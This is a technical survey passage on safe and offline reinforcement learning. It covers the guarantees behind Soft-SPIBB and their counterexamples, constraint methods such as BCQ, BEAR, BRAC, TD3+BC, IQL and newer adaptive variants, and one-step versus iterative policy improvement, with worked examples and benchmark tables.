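Nadjahi and colleagues called Soft-SPIBB "provably-safe". Their proof for the full algorithm, which improves the policy over many rounds, assumes a limit on how much uncertainty grows from one step to the next. For every state-action pair, the average uncertainty of the next pairs under the baseline must be at most κ times the pair's own uncertainty, where κ is below 1/γ.

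The proof requires this limit to keep the total error finite. Each step back multiplies an error by γ. If uncertainty can grow by a factor of κ with each step forward, the contributions add up to 1 + γκ + (γκ)² + …, which is finite only when γκ is below 1.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the assumption can fail for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The counterexample has a start state with one available action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 2 and the batch contains 100 visits to the start, split evenly so that each end state has 50 records. The uncertainty is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.10 at the start and to 1/√50 = 0.141 at each end state, so it grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. The assumption allows a factor of at most 1/γ, which is about 1.05 for γ = 0.95.

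An uneven split makes the ratio worse. With 90 visits to one end state and 10 to the other, the average uncertainty is (0.105 + 0.316)/2 = 0.211, more than twice the uncertainty at the start. A larger batch doesn't help, since with 10,000 visits the average is still at least 0.0141, compared with 0.01 at the start. In general, the visits to the start are divided among n end states, so the average uncertainty at the end states is at least √n times as large. The assumption fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ. Two end states are enough to break it for any γ above about 0.71, and a smaller γ requires more.

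The counterexample disproves the assumption, so the proof no longer holds, but it doesn't show an unsafe policy. It has only one action, which makes every policy the same. Scholl and colleagues also searched the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. They found no baseline and batch that satisfied the assumption for all state-action pairs at any discount factor above 0.6, and the original experiments had used 0.95. Soft-SPIBB's good results still stand, but only as experimental results.

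### A condition that works

Nadjahi and colleagues had proved a second theorem, which does not need the assumption but requires the new policy to be advantageous. Scholl and colleagues repaired it. Let Q̂(s, a) be the average return that the batch records after the baseline took action a in state s. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ Q̂(s, a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ Q̂(s, a) π_b(a|s),

in addition to staying within the budget B. If G is the largest possible size of a return, the new policy's return is then at most BG/(1 − γ) below the baseline's, with probability at least 1 − δ. The original theorem had used Q-values from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues could not see how the statistical inequality in the proof, Hoeffding's, applied to those, since it concerns averages of independent observations. Recorded returns are such observations, provided that they are independent of one another.

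The proof uses Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma, which adds up the new policy's average advantages. The condition keeps the estimated part of each average advantage at zero or above, and the budget keeps its estimation error below BG. The discount weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ).

Unlike the trust-region bound, this one does not depend on which states the new policy reaches, because the condition holds in every state. The uncertainty weights are also smaller than before because they bound the error of one average instead of a whole distribution over next states, so the term 2^|S| disappears.

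In exchange, the choice of action no longer accounts for improvements the new policy would make later. Suppose an action leads to a state where the baseline usually blunders but a better policy would do well. The returns recorded after that action are low, so the condition works against raising the action's probability, even if the new policy has already learned to avoid the blunder.

### The price of a guarantee

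Scholl and colleagues then measured what is lost by requiring the guarantees, using a small task called Wet Chicken. A boat drifts towards a waterfall on a 5×5 grid representing a river, and the reward rises as the boat nears the edge. If the boat goes over, it starts again at the far end. The program has five actions: drifting, paddling back at half or full strength, and moving left or right. The baseline steers the boat towards the middle of the river and tries to keep it there, with some random moves mixed in.

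For SPIBB, Scholl and colleagues calculated how large N, the required number of observations of each state-action pair, must be to limit the loss to 8 with δ = 0.05, when returns lie between 0 and 80. The paper prints 1,832,114, but its own values (25 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.95 and V = 20) give about 2.07 million. Entering 0.95 for δ gives the printed number, so the paper probably used the confidence level instead of the error probability. The printed formula also omits the square on V, and without it N would be only about 103,000. Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of the comparison because it would have returned the baseline. The corrected N slightly strengthens that conclusion, since allowing the policy to depart from the baseline on all 125 pairs would take at least 258 million recorded steps.

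Two methods remained. One was Soft-SPIBB with the added condition and a budget of B = 0.01, which also limits the loss to 8. It was run once with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of records, and once with an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also uses the spread of the recorded returns. The other was DUIPI, a pessimistic method that estimates the variance of every Q-value, including the part that comes from uncertain later values, and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the Q-value before choosing actions.

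For each method, the table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs and the guaranteed level. The baseline scored 29.5 and the optimum is 43.1.

| Recorded steps | Soft-SPIBB with condition, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB with condition, Maurer–Pontil | Guaranteed (both) | DUIPI | Guaranteed (DUIPI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
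| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a million steps, an average of 8,000 per pair, the Hoeffding version closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the optimum. The tighter inequality more than doubled that gain under the same guarantee. A stricter budget of 0.005 raised the guaranteed level to 25.5 but lowered the two results at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2. More data never raises the guaranteed level for this method, because the theorem only limits how far the policy can fall below the baseline.

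DUIPI is the only method in the table that guaranteed an improvement, from 500,000 steps onwards, but this guarantee relies on approximations. DUIPI treats errors in different Q-values as unrelated, estimates how they combine only to first order, and assumes that Q-values are normally distributed. The guarantees were meant to hold in 99% of runs but held in all of them, which suggests that they are too loose. The independence required by the Soft-SPIBB theorem is also hard to achieve here, because overlapping stretches of one long trajectory share many rewards.

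In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance alone. SPIBB's best threshold on Wet Chicken was N = 7, about 300,000 times smaller than its theorem requires. For Soft-SPIBB with the condition, the best settings were B = 1 and δ = 1, which give a guarantee with zero confidence that the loss will not exceed 800.

At these settings, the methods that penalise uncertain values, such as RaMDP, usually had better average results, especially with large batches. The methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, although DUIPI overtook them on random environments once the batches were large. On Wet Chicken, DUIPI had trouble estimating the variance. It also sometimes chose actions missing from the batch, until Scholl and colleagues added a rule against this. On both tasks, the best SPIBB method was another relaxed variant without a proof, in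 which only increases in probability count against the budget.

Such tuning requires information that a batch learner doesn't have. Scholl and colleagues chose each setting by its results in the true environment, and the best values differed greatly between tasks. RaMDP's κ was 0.05 on the random environments and 2 on Wet Chicken. SPIBB's N changed only from 10 to 7, which is a practical advantage because a user who cannot test policies has to guess the setting.

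### When nobody knows the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, but the records of a hospital show what doctors did and not the probabilities behind their choices. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline by how often each action appears in each state. They prove that the possible loss then grows by at most

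2R/(1 − γ) × √[(3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2M)],

where R is the largest reward, M the number of trajectories and δ′ an additional allowance for error. No setting of the algorithm can reduce this term. It depends on trajectories and not on single steps, because everything that happens in one trajectory may hang on the same early accident. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R = 1, δ′ = 0.05 and 2,000 trajectories, it comes to about 16, again far more than any possible return. The theorem extends whatever guarantee the underlying algorithm has, so for the original Soft-SPIBB it has nothing valid to extend.

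Simão and colleagues repeated each setting 250,000 times on random environments. On average, SPIBB performed slightly better with an estimated baseline than with the true one. On small batches, however, its lowest-scoring runs did worse with the estimated baseline, because SPIBB then mostly copies an inaccurate estimate. The difference disappeared with about 100 trajectories.

On the helicopter task, they trained each method on 1,000 batches and recorded how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average return of 2.27. They estimated the baseline with a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions, and separately with pseudo-counts. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of action values.

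| Method | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, network estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB, pseudo-count estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB, network estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB, pseudo-count estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| Double DQN | 0.1% | 7.6% |

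With 10,000 transitions, estimating the baseline with a network lowers performance only slightly. With 3,000, SPIBB with the network estimate averages 2.29, slightly above the baseline, but does worse than the baseline in about four runs out of ten. The estimate is the weak point because it scored only 1.47 on its own, and SPIBB falls back on it wherever data is scarce, which in a small batch is almost everywhere.

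Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, consider the loss from estimating the baseline more serious and report that SPIBB gets significantly worse without the true baseline. Both findings can hold if the loss depends on the size of the batch, as the helicopter results suggest.

Their own method, Decision Points RL, avoids the estimate by leaving uncertain states to the existing decision-maker, such as a clinician. In each state, it looks for actions that have at least N records and whose estimated value under the old policy is no lower than that policy's average value in the state. A state with at least one such action is a decision point, and the new policy chooses only among these actions. In any other state, it outputs "DEFER" and the clinician decides as before. A clinician can also review a short list of recommended changes more easily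 than a complete new policy.

To plan ahead, the method treats everything between two decision points as one long step, with the rewards and duration recorded in the batch. This lets it learn from states that are individually rare. Suppose 200 patients received a treatment and went on to 100 different conditions, two patients in each. A pessimistic method that penalises every rarely seen condition would lower its estimate of the treatment's value. But choosing a treatment requires only the average outcome over all 200 patients, which is ten times more precise than the average over any two. The same branching structure violated the assumption behind Soft-SPIBB.

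Sharma and colleagues state that their bounds depend on N, not on the number of states or actions, which would remove the factor that makes SPIBB's margin grow with problem size. The method works only while the old decision-maker is available to take over. Sharma and colleagues also note that evaluating the combined system still requires the old policy, either in a silent trial, where the program makes recommendations that nobody follows, or through an estimate from past records.

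## Keeping actions near the data: BCQ and TD3+BC

SPIBB's record counts help little with a robot whose joint angles and motor commands vary continuously. Researchers working on such robots therefore let the new policy take actions that resemble the recorded ones, though they disagree about how to define resemblance. Most of their tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with tasks such as Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward.

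### Same records, worse policy

Fujimoto and colleagues provided the early evidence by training DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learners on Hopper from three kinds of batch, without letting the learners act. DDPG, then a standard method for continuous actions, trains a critic together with a policy network that outputs the action with the highest value according to the critic.

For the first batch, another DDPG agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the learner received all of that agent's transitions. For the second, an agent trained in the environment with lighter noise while the learner trained alongside it, both using the same growing set of transitions. For the third, a fully trained agent acted as an expert and collected a million transitions.

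In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the agent that supplied the data. The second test is the most informative, because the two programs used the same algorithm and the same records, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the gap to the two networks' different initial policies. The shared records soon contain evidence against the actions that the acting agent's critic overrates, but not against those that the learner's critic overrates. The learner's value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable.

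Estimates were unstable even on the first batch, which was large and varied. On the expert's data, the learner quickly moved to actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task. Expert records contain few mistakes, so the critic learns little from them about how much a mistake reduces the return.

Kumar and colleagues later found the reverse pattern with TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Unconstrained TD3 often did well on data from a random policy and failed on near-optimal data. A random policy tries every action equally often, so the critic has to extrapolate less, and without a constraint this variety mattered more than the quality of the actions.

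### BCQ: choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), first trains a generative model G to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. To act, BCQ draws n candidates from G, and a second network ξ adjusts each by at most Φ. The critic then picks the best:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), for a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s).

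With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is imitation. As n approaches infinity and Φ covers the whole range of actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, n sets roughly how rare an action can be and still be considered. Ten draws include an action of probability 10% about 65% of the time, but an action of probability 1% only about 10% of the time.

BCQ also trains two critics and builds its target from λ times the lower estimate plus (1 − λ) times the higher. At λ = 0.75, estimates of 10 and 6 give 7, while two estimates of 8 give 8. Both pairs average 8, but disagreement between the critics lowers the target, and critics tend to disagree where data is scarce.

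The theory behind BCQ covers a simpler version for problems small enough to list in a table, which allows only actions recorded in the batch for the current state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this version matches or beats any behaviour policy from every state in the batch, on two conditions. The environment must be deterministic, so that one trial of an action reveals its exact result, and every recorded next state must have at least one action recorded from it, unless the episode ends there.

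We learn much less from one trial when outcomes are random. In the example with one familiar action and ten rare ones, every rare action appears in the batch, so this rule allows them all, and the learner still picks the one with the inflated estimate. Sampling from G helps somewhat, because if G reproduces the frequencies in the data, only about one in ten sets of ten candidates contains any rare action.

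With one set of hyperparameters, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. Plain imitation beat it only on expert data. A fourth test used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did far better than this noisy expert, while DDPG and imitation did poorly.

Later tests were less favourable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared several methods on data from a single behaviour policy and found that the existing batch methods did not outperform that policy. Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ's scores often tracked those of plain imitation, so it performed poorly on random data.

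### BEAR: staying within the support

Kumar and colleagues concluded that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the behaviour policy's probabilities. Their own method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims to constrain only the support. It maximises

the average of min(Q₁(s, a), …, Q_K(s, a)) over actions from π, subject to an average MMD between π and the data of at most ε.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of sampled actions, one from each policy, using a similarity score that is high for nearby actions and low for distant ones. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It is zero when the sets coincide. Estimating it requires samples from both policies but not their action probabilities. In simulations, Kumar and colleagues found that with few samples MMD responds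 mainly to differences in support, and that BEAR did slightly better with four samples than with ten.

The theoretical bounds are too loose to help choose the threshold in practice. Kumar and colleagues bound how much worse the data can cover the states visited by the allowed policies than those visited by the behaviour policy. With γ = 0.99, a support threshold of 10% and a rarest reachable state that makes up 1% of the data, this factor is about 8,900. The error bound also includes a factor of γ/(1 − γ)², or 9,900, so in total it multiplies the critic's average error by about 88 million.

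The experiments covered random, mediocre and near-optimal data, with five training runs each. On mediocre data, BEAR beat BCQ and TD3 by large margins. When trained on random data, it exceeded the data's average return, and when trained on near-optimal data, it matched the policy that generated the data. But performance still sometimes declined in long training runs, and Kumar and colleagues had no rule for when to stop.

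### What a mostly bad behaviour policy costs

An example with one state shows how much the choice between a density constraint and a support constraint can matter. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A with probability 0.90 and action B with probability 0.10, and the critic values A at 0.2 and B at 1.0. A density constraint limits how far the new policy's probabilities can move from the behaviour policy's, measured here by the KL divergence from the new policy to the behaviour policy. A support constraint with a threshold of 5% allows any mixture of A and B.

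| Rule | Probability of B | Reward if B is worth 1.0 | Reward if B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the behaviour policy | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence at most 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence at most 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Stay in the support | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the critic is right about B, the policy loses 0.40 of the available reward under the looser KL limit and 0.59 under the tighter one. This loss grows as the data gets worse. If only 1% of the records are of B, a KL limit of 0.5 caps B's probability at 0.22, and the reward drops to 0.38. A support constraint still allows a reward of 1.0 if its threshold is below 1%.

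The last column shows the case against the support constraint. If B's high estimate is an error, the support constraint loses all of the behaviour policy's reward, while the density constraints keep part of it. Support is the better choice only when the critic has enough records of the actions above the threshold to rank them correctly.

### BRAC: does the choice of distance matter?

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. Their framework, BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic), includes BEAR and similar methods as special cases. In its simpler form, the policy maximises

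average Q(s, a) over actions from π − α·D(π, π_b),

where π_b is the behaviour policy, D is any measure of distance and α sets the strength of the penalty. The other form also puts the penalty into the critic's target, which becomes r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − αD(π, π_b)], with D measured in the next state. The critic then lowers the value of an action if it leads to states where the policy will depart from the data.

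Wu and colleagues compared these variants under equal tuning. For each variant and task, they tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and kept the combination with the best average over five datasets of a million transitions. MMD, two estimates of KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance all performed about equally well. Penalising the critic's target as well was slightly better in most cases, though more sensitive to the settings. Two critics worked nearly as well as four. BCQ consistently beat the partly trained policy used to collect the data, but performed clearly worse than BRAC with a KL penalty.

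The results contradict Kumar and colleagues, who had reported that KL did worse than MMD on mediocre data even after hand-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that KL looked worse than MMD with the settings they had tuned for MMD. They also found that BEAR almost never kept the policy within its own MMD limit, ε. BEAR raises the penalty strength whenever the average MMD exceeds ε, and at the recommended ε the strength kept rising throughout training, so in practice BEAR just applied a large penalty.

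Wu and colleagues' evidence is stronger for comparing distances because of the equal search, but it is less informative about support matching. They briefly tried two distances designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit, but their data gave it little chance to help. Even in the datasets with the most random actions, about 68% of actions came from the partly trained policy, and matching the density of a reasonably good policy does little harm. Wu and colleagues expected the distinction between matching support and matching density to matter more in other settings, such as problems with few states.

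*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) proved that the critic's Q-values can diverge even when every update includes a penalty on the policy. The paper's improved method outscored the earlier methods that used such a penalty by 40% to 87%.

### TD3+BC: one extra term

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) asked how little needs to change for an online method to work on a fixed batch. Its answer, TD3+BC, adds one term to TD3's policy update ("BC" stands for behaviour cloning, or imitation). The policy, which outputs a single action π(s), maximises the average over the records of

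α·Q(s, π(s))/M − (π(s) − a)².

Here a is the recorded action and M is the average size of the Q-values, which keeps α from depending on the scale of the rewards. The method needs no model of the behaviour policy, and the paper reports that it matched the best methods of the time. In some later papers, including *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), α multiplies the squared distance, so a larger α tightens the constraint instead of loosening it as it does here.

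The squared distance pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which may not appear in the data. Suppose a car can steer left (−1) or right (+1) around an obstacle, and 90% of the records in one state steer left. The average action is −0.8. If the scaled critic value rises by 1 for each unit further right, the action with the best trade-off is −0.8 + α/2. At α = 1.6 the policy steers straight ahead into the obstacle, although no record contains that action.

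Reaching the right-hand route takes α = 3.6, but the same α applies in every state. In a state where every recorded action steers to +1 and the critic's slope is the same, α = 3.6 would move the policy to 2.8, far outside the data. A constraint loose enough to correct bad behaviour in one state can be much too loose in another where the behaviour was good.

A limit on the average distance from the data, like BEAR's, lets the policy stay close in some states and move far in others. The policy then moves furthest where the critic predicts the largest gains, which includes the states with the worst overestimates.

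### IQL: learning only from recorded actions

The methods described so far still ask the critic to value actions chosen by the new policy. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never does. It learns a state value V from the Q-values of the recorded actions by minimising the average of

w·(Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where the weight w is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, underestimating a good action costs much more than overestimating a poor one, so V approaches the highest recorded Q-value. The critic's target is then r + γV(s′), which contains no action that the batch lacks.

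In the state where 90% of the recorded actions are A and 10% are B, V is 0.28 at τ = 0.5, 0.60 at τ = 0.9 and 0.93 at τ = 0.99. If only 1% are B, V is 0.27 at τ = 0.9. A higher τ is therefore needed for V to reflect a rare good action, but it also gives more weight to lucky outcomes.

IQL obtains its policy by advantage-weighted imitation. The policy maximises the average over the records of

exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))·log π(a|s).

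At β = 0, this copies the data. A larger β favours actions with higher values, and *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes β as interpolating between the behaviour policy and the greedy one. It also notes that TD3+BC's policy update can replace this step, but the policy may then output actions that are not in the data again.

In a single state, the weighting multiplies each action's recorded frequency by exp(βQ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 3, a 10% share for B grows to 55%, but a 1% share grows only to 10%. To give B a probability of 90%, β must be about 5.5 in the first case and 8.5 in the second. A larger β also amplifies errors in Q, so an estimate that is 0.5 too high multiplies an action's relative weight by about 16 at β = 5.5 and about 70 at β = 8.5.

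Kostrikov and colleagues report that IQL can improve substantially on the best behaviour in the data. It can do this using only recorded actions because the policy can follow a good choice from one trajectory in one state and a good choice from another trajectory in the next. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that learning only from recorded actions becomes too cautious when the data contain few near-optimal actions, which is common when actions are continuous.

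### When poor trajectories dominate the data

Mao and colleagues also give a general bound on what a density constraint allows. If the total variation distance from the behaviour policy is at most d in every state and rewards lie between 0 and R, then

J(π) ≤ J(π_b) + 2Rd/(1 − γ)².

They conclude that a policy under a density constraint can stay far from optimal even when the batch contains optimal actions. The two-action state shows that they are right, but this bound is too loose to prove it for realistic distances. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the bound allows a gain of 2,000 on a task where no return exceeds 100. It is the cap on gains that follows from Kakade and Langford's lemma, with the actual advantage replaced by the largest possible one.

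One response is to change what the policy imitates. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list several methods that give more weight to better trajectories or actions, including one by Hong and colleagues from 2023. Suppose 95 of 100 trajectories have a return of 0.2, five have a return of 1.0, and the learner weights each by e raised to five times its return. The five good trajectories then supply about 74% of the total weight, so the policy can stay close to the weighted data while giving up much less return.

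These weights reduce the effective sample size, so averages over the 100 trajectories are about as noisy as unweighted averages over nine. If outcomes are random, some of the five may also have high returns because of luck rather than good actions, and weighting by return cannot correct for this.

Mao and colleagues instead propose a neighbourhood constraint, which lets the critic's target use any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. The method therefore needs no model of the behaviour policy but can still find better actions nearby. The permitted distance is ε·exp(−αA(s, a)), where A is the recorded action's advantage, so the search is wider around poor actions, where there is more to gain. With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the distance is about 0.27 for an advantage of −1 and 0.04 for an advantage of +1.

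Mao and colleagues' method, ANQ, finds the best action in each neighbourhood, uses IQL's weighted average to approximate the best across neighbourhoods, and trains the policy to imitate the improved actions. They report that ANQ achieves the best results on standard benchmarks and outperforms other constraints on noisy or small datasets.

Mao and colleagues prove that with enough samples the neighbourhoods approximate the behaviour policy's support, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. For a robot with six motor commands, halving the distance multiplies that number by at least 64. The samples must also all come from the same state, but a batch with continuous states usually has only one action per state, so in practice the method depends on the networks generalising between similar states.

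### Tuning the strength for each dataset

A constraint strength that suits one dataset often fails on another. Tan and colleagues compared methods on D4RL, a standard collection of batch datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. TD3+BC used the same setting on every dataset, while ReBRAC, a descendant of BRAC, had separate settings for each. On HalfCheetah with expert data, TD3+BC scored 100.4, close to ReBRAC's 105.9. With random data, it scored 10.6 to ReBRAC's 29.5. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, TD3+BC scored 100 in the smallest maze and 2.5 in the largest.

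Tan and colleagues' own method, ASPC, adjusts TD3+BC's α during training. It makes a trial policy update with the current α, then changes α according to how well the updated policy does on the combined objective. Two further terms discourage sudden jumps in the Q-values and in the distance from recorded actions. The table gives average scores over four training runs. The fourth method, wPC, is one of the methods that give better actions more weight.

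| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | wPC | ASPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | one for all | per dataset | per dataset | one for all | one for all |
| Locomotion (18 datasets) | 70.7 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 82.1 |
| Maze2d (3 datasets) | 68.9 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 147.2 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 35.4 | 58.3 | 76.8 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

The fairest comparison is between TD3+BC and ASPC, because both used one setting and the same improved critic, so ASPC's lead is evidence for adjusting α. The size of that lead is uncertain on locomotion. The paper prints identical TD3+BC scores and standard deviations for Hopper and Walker2d on three datasets, which suggests a copying error. The 18 printed TD3+BC scores also average 69.1, not the stated 70.7, while the other methods' averages match their scores. The maze results do not have these problems, and ASPC's lead there is large.

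ASPC did about as well as ReBRAC on locomotion without separate tuning and much better in Maze2d, but slightly worse in AntMaze, where wPC beat both. ReBRAC's scores in the largest AntMaze tasks varied by about 25 points between runs, so differences of two or four points in the AntMaze average mean little.

Tan and colleagues also prove that an idealised update cannot lower performance if the rise in Q-values outweighs a penalty for moving away from the data. The algorithm only approximates this condition and measures the rise with its own critic, so an action whose value the critic overestimates can still satisfy it.

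Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, adjust the type of constraint as well as its strength. Their policy is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α)·π_b(a|s)^(λ/α),

where α controls how random the policy is. At λ = 0, the behaviour policy's probabilities drop out and only its support matters. At λ = α, the formula gives the KL-penalised policy, which has the same form as advantage-weighted imitation. For much larger λ, the recorded frequencies dominate the values.

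In the two-action state with α = 0.5, B's probability is 83% at λ = 0 and 35% at λ = α. At λ = 2α it is 6%, less than in the data, and the expected reward falls to 0.25, below the behaviour policy's 0.28. When a constraint of this kind is too strong, it makes the most common action even more common instead of reproducing the behaviour policy. This lowers performance when that action is bad.

The algorithm, ACPO, raises λ when the average log-probability of the new policy's actions under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold, and lowers it otherwise. The user therefore chooses a threshold instead of a constraint, but the threshold still applies to the average over all states. Han and colleagues report that ACPO achieved the best overall results on D4RL and a newer benchmark, NeoRL2. ACPO also has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities from the batch, and these estimates are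 least reliable for the rare actions that λ is supposed to control.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the critic could help choose such settings without live tests. They compared the average Q-value with the true return across settings and training runs. The Q-values were a poor guide, even when they stayed within a plausible range. On smaller datasets, they also struggled to find any setting that worked consistently across training runs.

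## One improvement step or many

Repeated updates on a fixed batch let small policy changes add up, and they require the critic to evaluate policies that did not collect the data. Stopping after one step is the simplest way to avoid both problems.

### Evaluating the behaviour policy once

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested how well a single step works. Their method first trains a critic to evaluate the behaviour policy, using the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action in the records. It then fixes the critic and trains a new policy against it, constrained to stay close to the behaviour policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one step can contain many training iterations. In the 2021 experiments, it contained 100,000 policy updates.

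The critic must still estimate the value of the new policy's actions, so extrapolation error can lead to poor action choices. But training targets never include those estimates, so an error in one state cannot spread to earlier ones.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared this with two methods that also evaluate the new policy. One ran five rounds, retraining the critic on the current policy before each new improvement. The other, like most methods of the time, alternated between critic and policy throughout training. All three used the same code and a KL penalty. The researchers chose the penalty's strength from six values by testing policies in the simulator. The table gives average D4RL scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with ten training runs each.

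| Source of the data | One step | Five rounds | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

They also compared the best of three one-step variants with the best published scores of iterative methods. The one-step variants won on 10 of 16 datasets, tied on one and lost on five, including all three with random data. On random HalfCheetah data, the iterative score was 35.4 and the one-step score was 6.9. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) proposed a different method with a single evaluation as a baseline that iterative methods ought to beat, and found it competitive on part of D4RL.

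### Why repeated evaluation goes wrong

Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. As the policy moves away from the data, fewer records are relevant to the actions it takes. To isolate this effect, they saved policies at various points of alternating training on HalfCheetah and trained a new critic for each on separate data. The new critic's error tended to be larger for policies further from the behaviour policy in KL divergence. A strong penalty kept the error down, but all three methods then scored about the same, because the policy moved too little for a new evaluation to add much.

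The second cause is that each round exploits errors left by the last. Suppose the batch leads the critic to misjudge the immediate reward of each state-action pair by a fixed amount ε(s, a), whichever policy it evaluates. The estimated value of a policy is then its true value plus

E[ε(s₀, a₀) + γε(s₁, a₁) + γ²ε(s₂, a₂) + …],

so the errors act like extra rewards. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and ε is 0.05 in one region and zero elsewhere. If the behaviour policy spends 1% of its time there, its estimated return is too high by 0.05. The estimate for a policy that always stays there is too high by 5. The first improvement moves the policy a little towards the region, the next evaluation makes the region look better still, and the next improvement moves the policy further in.

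To separate this effect from distribution shift, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the critics used in training with critics trained on independent data. The critics used in training increasingly overestimated the policies' values. The independent critics also had large errors, but without the same upward bias.

More rounds of improvement can still help if the data covers the errors well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a 15×15 grid in which one corner gives a reward of 1 and the squares along two walls give −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner knows where each move leads and estimates only the rewards. When the behaviour policy mixed 20% optimal play with 80% random moves, one step gave the best policy, and later rounds moved the policy towards wall squares whose recorded rewards happened to be high.

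They then replaced the optimal play with a policy that heads for the walls, and repeated improvement steps did much better than one. The batch now contained enough visits to the walls to estimate their rewards well. The behaviour policy also reached the good corner less often, so its values gave a single step less information about the reward there.

Random robot data resembles this second case. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random HalfCheetah data with data from a partly trained policy, one step outperformed many with surprisingly little data from the trained policy. They have no theory that predicts the crossover. The trust-region guarantee does apply to one step, because its critic evaluates the policy that collected the data, but they used a much weaker penalty than the guarantee may require.

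### Many small steps from one evaluation

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* improves the policy in up to 1,000 small steps on a fixed batch. It first imitates the behaviour policy and estimates that policy's advantages. Each step then maximises the average advantage while limiting the importance ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the latest accepted policy. Once the ratio leaves a band around 1, moving it further away does not increase the objective. This rule comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method.

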